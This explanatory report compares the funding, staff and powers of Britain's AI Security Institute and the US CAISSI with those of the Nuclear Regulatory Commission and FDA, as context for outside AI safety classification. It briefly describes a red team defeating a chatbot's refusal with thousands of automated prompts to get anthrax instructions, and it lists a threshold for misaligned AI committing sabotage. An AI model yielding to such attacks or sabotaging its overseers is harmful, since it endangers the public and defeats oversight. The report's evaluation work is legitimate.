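# Budgets and technical staffing of government AI evaluators compared with nuclear and drug regulators

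## What AI evaluators do now and what assigning safety levels would add

Government AI evaluators are public bodies that test AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute and was called CAISI from June 2025 until 2026. Both test the most capable models and share their findings, but the companies that build the models still decide how dangerous each one is and what protection it needs.

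Unlike AI developers, nuclear and drug companies need a public agency's approval before they can operate a reactor or sell a new drug. In the US, these agencies are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Whether a public body could take over the equivalent decision for AI depends largely on its resources.

### How evaluators test a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available when its developer trains it. Companies that train such models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Fortune, 2026), are called frontier developers. Their models are general-purpose, so a model that can repair a program may also be able to find the flaw that lets an attacker into it. Nobody can tell from a model's design whether it has this ability, so someone has to test it.

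A dangerous-capability evaluation is a set of tests for one kind of serious harm. The tester gives the model tasks that someone intent on that harm would need to complete, scores the attempts, and judges how much real help the model would give. Anthropic publishes its results for each Claude model in a "system card". The card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers chemical and biological weapons, AI research and development, and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developer intends). The biological tests included designing RNA sequences and predicting whether virus shells would package their genetic material. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also reported five tests of hacking skill, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) tried the model on a cyber range, a mock computer network for practising attacks. AISI also tests how well safeguards prevent misuse and studies whether models can copy themselves,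 manipulate people or escape human control.

A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the tester failed to bring it out. In a review of the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking many answers and keeping the best, or letting the model reason step by step. The company thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, but an outside tester with less time and less access to the model than its developer could easily leave out the same steps.

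### AI safety levels and what remains of them

An AI safety level is a grade based on how dangerous a model's capabilities are, and each level has required safeguards. Anthropic introduced its levels, known as ASLs, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised at the time to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before adequate safeguards were ready.

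Anthropic has since loosened the scheme in stages. From October 2024, "ASL" referred only to a group of safeguards, no longer to the model itself. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that hold the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic then issued a full rewrite on 24 February 2026, announcing it as the third version of a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026).

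Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, keeps the ASLs only as names for the safeguards on existing models. ASL-3 is the level in practical use, and Anthropic has committed to maintaining or improving it. It includes classifiers (software that screens requests and answers for dangerous content), access controls for trusted users who may bypass the classifiers, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security measures against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). For more capable models, the policy now sets out four capability thresholds and, for each, an argument that a developer should be able to make. It does not define an ASL-4 or ASL-5 with a list of controls, because Anthropic found such lists too rigid.

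| Threshold | What the AI can do | What a developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Give significant help to people with basic technical training | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing it |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | The same holds for well-resourced attackers |
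| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly commit sabotage where people rely on it heavily, for example inside an AI company | The AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially likelier |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Neither states, nor company insiders, nor the AI itself will become a likely cause of catastrophe |

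These arguments are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to meeting them alone. It argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Its promise to delay now applies only if it has a clear lead with a model past the automated-research threshold, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk.

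Anthropic has also slowed down beyond what the policy requires. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had delayed the first training stage of its next models by at least six weeks and had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. It will also wait 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model for research on its successors, a step that chief executive Dario Amodei called experimental (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No outside body ordered these measures or could enforce them.

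### The developer as its own examiner

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's specialists draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether to go ahead. The board and an oversight trust are told afterwards. They have to approve the decision only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

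In a typical result, reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. It therefore applied the same ASL-3 protections as for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic took the measurements, set the threshold and chose the safeguards itself.

The automated-research threshold is much harder to apply. Anthropic counts the pace of progress as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the old rate. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double the pace it would be 81-fold (9 × 9). The threshold also requires it to be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

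In autumn 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, examined evidence from inside Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that AI itself was much of the reason (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

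Days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pointed out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had concluded the opposite about that model and called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, since one concerns the company and the other a single model. The difference matters because Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a model crosses this threshold and the company has cut important evidence from the public risk report. Its Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on what the policy means.

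### The work of external classification

External classification is the assignment of a model's safety level by a body other than its developer. That body would first need access to the model. AISI gets models before release through collaboration with the companies, and CAISI gets them through voluntary agreements. President Trump's June 2026 executive order provides for a 30-day government review period, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land. Fortune described the arrangement as a voluntary collaboration. Voluntary access may be enough for research, but it is unreliable for classification because a developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to take part. Access just before release would also come late for two of Anthropic's four thresholds, misaligned AI and automated research, because both can cause harm inside the company before the model is released.

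The next step is testing. The body could run every test itself, or it could check the developer's results and repeat a few tests. Running every test gives an independent answer but takes a lot of staff and computing power. Checking takes less of both, but it means the developer decides what to test.

Judging the evidence is probably the hardest part to staff. The misalignment case alone in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight main claims and runs to nearly sixty pages before its appendix. Much of it depends on whether something is "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely", which test scores do not settle. In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that ruling out the threshold it then used for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

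METR's work gives a rough idea of the time involved. For one of its two reports, METR analysed company data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees to study one kind of risk at one developer. This compares only loosely with a 30-day review, because METR was studying a company's rate of progress, while a government reviewer would assess a single model. But a full classification would also have to cover weapons, hacking and misalignment.

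The body then needs a scale to make its decision, and Anthropic's current policy would not supply one for future models. The body could write its own levels with fixed criteria, which developers can plan around but which go out of date quickly. Or it could rule on each developer's safety argument, which suits a fast-moving technology better but requires senior experts for every case. Anthropic admits that this second approach has a weakness, because one party's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

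Developers would contest decisions that delayed them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports regulation, yet he called his own company's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US firms are rarely more than a few months apart. An appeal needs lawyers, reviewers who took no part in the original decision, and a record of the reasons. That record is hard to produce when the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its conclusions, but a public body that held up a product on evidence nobody else may read would find its decision harder to defend.

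A grade can also go out of date as a model improves or new evidence appears. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic repeated its full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of improvements to a trained model. The company had lengthened that interval from three months because its teams were prioritizing frequent testing over thorough testing. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". It had already discussed the change in its August 2026 risk report, and it cited recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. A public body would have to keep grades current for several developers at once. Anthropic alone released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and at least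 half a dozen other models over roughly the same period.

### Evaluators and regulators

CAISSI, which is housed in the US standards agency NIST, evaluates AI models and reports what it finds. The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page covers voluntary agreements, unclassified evaluations and help with voluntary standards, but does not include the power to approve or reject a model, as a regulator could. AISI informs ministers and supports the companies' own safety decisions.

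Recent US policy has mostly added voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described as a set of voluntary commitments. They concern internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

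In June 2026, Anthropic called for governments to have the authority to block risky models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In its July policy, the company wrote that outside parties should probably decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whose arguments are adequate. Anthropic's support weakens the objection that no frontier developer would accept an outside judge, though it does not prove that a government could do the job.

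A body could assign safety levels without having the power to refuse approval, if a statute set the safeguards for each level and another agency enforced them. It would still have to do nearly all the work above, and it would face the same appeals, because the level would determine what the developer could do.

The two American regulators show what it takes to make binding decisions of this sort. The NRC decides whether a company may build and operate a civilian nuclear reactor. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. Both are useful comparisons because they judge technical evidence case by case, on products that can do grave harm, from applicants who know the product better than the agency does. Both also publish their budgets and staff numbers. The comparison has limits, including one that directly affects cost. Drug companies run the clinical trials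 and the FDA reviews the results, whereas AISI and CAISI do much of the testing themselves.

### What limits an evaluator's output

Four things limit how much an evaluator can do: money, people, computing power and access to models.

Public bodies get their money mainly from appropriations, which a legislature grants from general taxation, and user fees, which regulated companies pay towards the cost of their regulator. Appropriations keep agencies independent of the industry, but their funding then depends on each year's politics. Fees can grow with the workload, but they make an agency's income depend on the companies it oversees.

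Agencies count their people in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full working year, so two people on half time make one FTE. The all-in cost of an FTE is the salary plus benefits, offices and other overhead. If a scientist earns $200,000 and the rest comes to $100,000, the all-in cost is $300,000, and a budget of $30 million pays for 100 such scientists and not 150. (The figures are only for illustration.)

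Evaluators need computing power because they have to run the model, often many times on the same task. Specialists call this inference compute, as distinct from the much larger amounts used for training. Evaluators can buy it, but some rely on the companies they examine to provide it. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of a model.

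Access is the one input an evaluator cannot buy. Without it, even a well-funded, well-staffed evaluator can study only what the public can already use. A developer can grant access, as Anthropic did for METR, and can set conditions on what the evaluator may publish. A legislature can also compel developers to provide access.

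## Money and staff at the UK and US evaluators

The UK's AISI has about nine times the yearly budget of its American counterpart, CAISI. Neither body can compel a developer to hand over a model, so AISI's larger budget did not help in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld a new model from it before release.

### AISI's budget

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave its funding as £66 million per financial year on its website in June 2026. That is about $89 million at the rate used in October in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million.

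Official announcements and press reports also contain several larger sums, some of which overlap. In 2023, the government allocated £100 million to the taskforce that became AISI. The next large sum came from the 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years ahead. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that DSIT received £2 billion to carry out the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, including £240 million for AISI.

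The annual value of the £240 million depends on whether the government classes it as day-to-day or capital spending. According to DSIT's budget memorandum for 2026–27 (DSIT, 2026), the review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets up to 2029–30. The money therefore comes to £80 million a year over three years if it is day-to-day spending, or £60 million a year over four if it is capital. Four years is likelier, because DSIT counts research and development as capital spending and AISI is a research organisation. Four years also fits an Associated Press report of November 2026, which put CAISSI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, implying a budget of about $80 million, or £60 million. AISI's own figure is slightly higher.

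A May 2026 New York Times article, republished in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), put the government's backing for AISI at £360 million but did not say over how many years. This is probably everything the government had committed since 2023, including money for future years, since the original £100 million and the £240 million add up to a similar amount, £340 million. Adding the £240 million to the £360 million would therefore probably count the same money twice. The £360 million also equals the £240 million plus a further £120 million that the Treasury announced in October, but the article came out five months before that announcement.

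The October money looks new. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) described the £120 million as additional, and in May DSIT had reported no extra Treasury funding since the Spending Review. AISI is to spend it on research, testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year and bring AISI's annual total to about £106 million ($142 million). Over four years, it would add £30 million a year.

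The Treasury's package also included money outside AISI's budget: £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for a national cyber shield. The biosecurity initiative includes a £100 million laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The two companies could therefore contribute twice as much as the government, at least at list prices. That may be acceptable for a laboratory that studies pathogens, but it would be much harder to defend at a body that graded the same companies' products.

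Parliament votes DSIT's money under broad headings. The heading that covers AI also covers broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. For 2026–27 it holds £147.8 million for day-to-day spending and £451.1 million for capital. DSIT can change its internal allocations during the year, and ministers decide where to move any money left over. The government can therefore raise AISI's funding quickly, as happened in October, but could cut it almost as easily if it lost interest.

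### AISI's staff and how they spend their time

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, according to its website, DSIT's annual report of July 2026 (DSIT (2026)) and an October speech by AI minister Kanishka Narayan (Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The website lists policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so the whole institute must be larger than 100 people. The New York Times article gave AISI "roughly 100 employees", probably because the newspaper mistook the technical staff for the total. None of these numbers is in full-time equivalents, so comparisons with the nuclear and drug regulators can only be rough.

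Technical salaries take a fairly small part of the budget. The Star reports that pay below the senior leaders is capped at £145,000, so 100 technical staff would earn at most about £14.5 million, or 22% of the £66 million budget. AISI also has more than £15 million for research grants. If it paid out £15 million of that in one year, it would still have around £36 million for pensions and other employment costs, its remaining staff, offices, contractors and any computing power it buys beyond its access to public supercomputers.

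Many of the technical staff do research other than testing. Of the seven research areas on AISI's website, four mostly measure what models can do or how well their protections hold: cyber misuse, safeguards, autonomy and influence on people. The other three are mostly about solutions: alignment, overseeing models that may be misaligned (control), and preparing society for wider use of AI. If 100 people were divided evenly among the seven areas, about 57 would work on testing. The real split may be quite different, but the number of people who test models is clearly below 100.

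The New York Times article describes a team of four trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused to list the ingredients, so the team used its own program to send thousands of automated prompts until the chatbot produced a list of materials and instructions. The same red team (testers who act as attackers) took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. AISI passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

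A handful of people can break a safeguard in hours. But assigning a safety level would often require showing that a determined attacker would not get through, and a few hours of failed attempts are poor evidence of that.

Workload is the other difficulty. By the time of DSIT's annual report for the period to March 2026, AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, an average of about one a month since it was founded in November 2023. Anthropic alone released new models almost as often in 2026, so AISI's average pace would only just have kept up with one developer. AISI has grown since 2023 and can presumably work faster now, but the depth of its tests varied with the access and time it had.

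Some of AISI's work reduces costs for others. Its staff built Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose that AISI do more of this by helping British testing firms become trusted suppliers and by researching how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset, and do not want it to become a research funder. They favour moving away from pre-release tests partly because this would free up capacity, but external classification would need more capacity than the move would free.

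Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director of AISI in May 2026. Henry de Zoete was director by September, and by late November he shared the title with Nate Burnikell.

### CAISSI's budget and the bill to make it permanent

Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for the American center in fiscal year 2026, so the center could receive less, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center also had a $10 million loan, or about $5 million a year over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to upgrade their technology. Such a loan can pay for equipment or a short project, but it is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

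The budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, was $27 million. The center does not seem to have received the increase. On 8 November the Associated Press still reported its allocation as $10 million a year (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish the center in law. At present a president can rename it or change its purpose, and it has had three names in three years. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 and change the center's name to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

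Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million a year, arguing that the center would have too many duties for the smaller sum, but then withdrew it. He conceded that nobody yet knew exactly how much the center needed and expected a better estimate by the time the bill reached the House floor. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported more than $20 million but did not want the argument over money to delay the bill.

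The bill as approved would authorize $120 million over six years, less than the $161 million that Britain added to AISI's funding in one announcement. Obernolte's $100 million a year would put the center's budget slightly above AISI's current $89 million, but below AISI's likely budget with the October money. He did not present his figure as the cost of a regulator, since the bill does not make the center one.

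The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the center may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew that amendment too, saying the right number was not yet clear. If the limit stays, the center might spend a larger budget on computing power or outside contracts and still have too few people who can judge the results.

The Associated Press called the center "tiny". At an all-in cost of $300,000 per person, its $10 million budget would pay for about 33 people if none of it went to computing power. The number could be somewhat higher if staff cost less or other agencies lend people. The center has at least five developers to cover. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to pre-release reviews in the US (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*), and the White House also wants OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models to go through American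 tests. With 33 people, the center would have six or seven for each company, including managers and administrators.

### CAISSI's directors, its silence and the White House

CAISI has had no permanent director since July 2026. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after roughly three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

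The center also stopped publishing its safety evaluations of AI systems. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had suddenly stopped, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. Without the reports, outsiders cannot count the center's tests or check how good they are, so there is no US count of models tested, like AISI's 30, to compare with the $10 million.

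Control of the center has meanwhile shifted towards the White House. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center about six months earlier, around the time the April director was appointed and left. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change.

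In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the center has around 33 people, the three in the October plan are nearly a tenth of its staff.

Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. For a body that only advises, influence may be worth some loss of independence, because its advice has no effect if nobody reads it. Independence would matter more if the center assigned safety levels, because a developer given a strict level, or a rival of one given a lenient level, could plausibly blame politics.

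CAISSI is one of several participants in the government reviews that followed the June 2026 executive order. Reuters described it as playing a role in the framework for testing frontier models before deployment, and the Office of the National Cyber Director has intervened over who sees new models first. Outsiders cannot easily tell which agency runs which test. In September, Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported growing concern about the secrecy of the administration's AI security framework. CAISSI's $10 million excludes any spending by other agencies on these reviews, so it understates what the US government as a whole spends on testing.

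| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million, about $89 million (June 2026) | $10 million (November 2026) |
| Further money | £120 million, about $161 million, over several years (October 2026) | $20 million a year in a bill that one House committee has approved (June 2026) |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams (July 2026) | About 33 in all, estimated from the budget at $300,000 each (November 2026) |
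| Leadership | Two directors (November 2026) | Acting director, who also heads NIST (November 2026) |
| Publication | Publishes research but keeps much of it private (May 2026) | Has stopped publishing its evaluations (November 2026) |
| Power to demand or block a model | None (November 2026) | None (November 2026) |

### How AISI lost access to new models

In April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. DSIT's annual report in July recorded access agreements with the major frontier developers.

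By early September the arrangement had broken down. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to AISI. It was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*) called this the second blow to AISI within a month.

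Later reporting suggests that Anthropic was going along with a US government request, although early headlines made it sound like the company's own decision. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that the developers were American companies and that the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. Anthropic had announced Mythos 5.1 as available only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the government to widen access. Sean Cairncross, who runs the Office, is also one of the two officials to whom CAISSI's senior staff were to report.

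On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed itself and developers could again share models with AISI before release (relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Narayan confirmed it the next day. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. It lasted longer for Anthropic's models, as Mythos 5.1 was known to have been withheld by 9 September, at least 32 days before the reversal.

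A month-long gap would use up the whole 30-day review period in the American executive order, and three new models came out during this one. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Even when AISI has a model, it may not learn much about how the developer made it. AISI says on its website that it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times article reported that its researchers receive no information about how top models are trained. The two accounts may refer to different things, such as a company's safety methods and its training data. A lack of information about training would matter for classification, most of all for the thresholds on misaligned AI and automated research.

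### What new powers would require

AISI relies on developers' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could change that. In his October speech, Narayan promised that the British government would legislate "wherever necessary" and recalled Britain's factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Parliament's earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The example supports giving AISI more staff as well as more power.

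A British law would also have limited reach. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, and most developers would probably comply to keep access to the market. But Mythos 5.1 was not generally available in Britain, so such a law would not have obliged Anthropic to submit it, and the US government could still have asked the company to refuse.

The US government has more leverage over the same companies, though not through CAISSI, which has neither the staff nor the authority to decide when a release should be blocked. Earlier in 2026 the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, as Stan noted. On 9 October the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September relies on what President Trump called "tremendous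 self-policing", and the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies.

AISI's influence comes from advising ministers. On 29 November 2026 its two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. The next day Burnham read passages aloud to a parliamentary committee and described the occasion as the start of a new conversation about AI, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He published the letter that afternoon. He wants a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, when Britain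 holds the group's presidency.

AISI also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). This is a problem for any scheme of safety levels, because even a well-staffed evaluator that measures a model's capabilities accurately and assigns the right level might be unable to promise that the safeguards required at that level would hold.

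## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is funded and staffed

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees 95 operating power reactors and, unlike AISI and CAISI, can refuse to let a company operate. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 was $971.5 million, enough for 2,802 full-time equivalents (FTEs), according to the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. For fiscal year 2027, the agency asked Congress for $892.3 million and 2,606 FTEs.

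The NRC's 2026 budget comes to about $347,000 per FTE, which covers contractors, travel and rent as well as pay. This is somewhat more than the $300,000 per FTE used earlier to estimate CAISI's headcount.

### Where the staff work

| Work | Budget, 2026 | FTEs, 2026 | FTEs requested, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating reactors | $411.6 million | 1,380 | 1,276 |
| New reactors | $90.7 million | 317 | 306 |
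| Nuclear materials and waste | $141.4 million | 463 | 419 |
| Corporate support | $309.0 million | 574 | 542 |
| Inspector General | $18.8 million | 68 | 63 |
| Total | $971.5 million | 2,802 | 2,606 |

About half the staff work on reactors that already have a licence. In 2026 that group included 485 full-time equivalents for oversight (mostly inspection), 325 for licensing and 99 for research. Another 314 were supervisors and support staff attached to the reactor programme.

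The NRC needs 325 people for licensing work on reactors that already have licences because operators keep changing their plants and need permission for many of the changes. For 2027 the NRC forecast 522 licence amendments and exemptions, or between five and six per reactor, plus 255 other licensing tasks. It also examines the people who run the control rooms. An AI evaluator would face similar work whenever a developer updated a model that already had a safety level.

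The new-reactor staff review designs, sites and construction permits, and advise companies that have not yet applied. The materials and waste staff handle fuel factories, spent fuel, the dismantling of old plants, and radioactive sources in hospitals and industry. Little of the materials and waste work has a counterpart in AI, so the roughly 1,700 FTEs for operating and new reactors are a better basis for comparison than the full 2,802. Those reactor staff would still need a share of corporate support, which takes nearly a third of the budget and includes computer systems, buildings, finance, personnel, legal advice and the commissioners' offices.

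### How the industry pays for its regulator

Congress requires the NRC to recover about 100% of its budget from the companies it regulates, except for activities the law excludes. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives the calculation.

Fees must cover about $819 million, or 84%, of the agency's $971.5 million budget. Taxpayers pay for the other $152.6 million, which funds activities excluded from the fee requirement. These include support for state regulators, homeland security work, international activities and the development of rules for advanced reactors.

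The NRC must first charge for work that benefits a particular company, such as reviewing its application or inspecting its plant. These service fees come under 10 CFR Part 170, and the NRC bills most of them by the hour. It expected them to bring in $188.2 million in 2026. The other $630.6 million comes from annual fees under Part 171, which companies owe for holding a licence.

To set the annual fee for power reactors, the NRC takes the cost of regulating them ($682.4 million), subtracts the service fees it expects from them ($158.6 million) and adds $3.8 million in smaller items. It divides the resulting $527.6 million among 95 reactors, which comes to $5.554 million each. It also charges each reactor $325,000 towards regulating spent fuel and decommissioning, for a total of about $5.9 million.

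The NRC recovers most licensing and inspection costs through hourly charges and almost all other costs through the annual fee. This gives research, rule-writing and training a steady source of income, even though no company would order them for itself. But each company's annual fee depends on how many others share the cost. The Palisades plant in Michigan rejoined the operating fleet in 2025. Without it, each of the other 94 reactors would have paid about $59,000 more to cover the same total. If the NRC's method applied to five or six frontier developers and one left, the others' annual fees would rise by a fifth or more.

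### The price of an hour

The NRC's hourly rate has to cover the reviewer's time and a share of the organisation behind the reviewer. The formula is:

Hourly rate = budgeted cost ÷ (direct FTEs × productive hours per FTE)

The budgeted cost for 2026 is $788.9 million. This includes $361.3 million for the pay and benefits of direct staff (those who do licensing, inspection and similar work), $115.3 million for indirect support within the programmes, and $312.3 million for agency-wide support. The total excludes contractors who work directly on a case, because the NRC generally bills for them separately.

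The agency had 1,582.1 direct FTEs and expected 1,481 productive hours from each. The productive hours leave out holidays, sick leave, training and general administration. A full year of 40-hour weeks would be 2,080 hours, so the NRC counts on about 71% of it. The calculation is then:

$788.9 million ÷ (1,582.1 × 1,481) = $788.9 million ÷ 2,343,090 hours = $337 an hour

Only about $154 of the $337 hourly rate pays for the person doing the work. At this rate, a full year of that person's productive time costs almost $500,000, well above the agency-wide average of $347,000, because the rate for direct staff also covers the cost of everyone else.

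The formula can also raise the hourly rate companies pay when staff leave, even if costs fall. In 2025 the rate was $318. The budgeted cost it has to cover then fell by 3.3%, but direct hours fell by almost 9%, so the rate rose by about 6%.

Companies that apply to build advanced reactors pay a reduced rate of $154 an hour. The NRC bases this rate only on the pay and benefits of direct reactor-safety staff. Taxpayers covered $19.4 million of the excluded overhead in 2026.

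### How many people one plant needs

The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. These agency employees work at the site permanently, watch daily operations and respond when something goes wrong. Specialists from the regional offices visit to inspect areas such as engineering, radiation protection and security.

Since April 2000 the NRC has inspected nuclear plants under its Reactor Oversight Process. Every plant gets a baseline programme of inspections, however well it performs. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations and most senior staff official, gave the yearly hours per site and proposed cutting them by 38%. Such estimates are usually based on a site with two pressurised-water reactors.

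| Area of inspection | Hours a year before the cut | Hours proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem-finding, performance data and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |
| FTEs, at 1,481 productive hours each | 1.36 | 0.84 |

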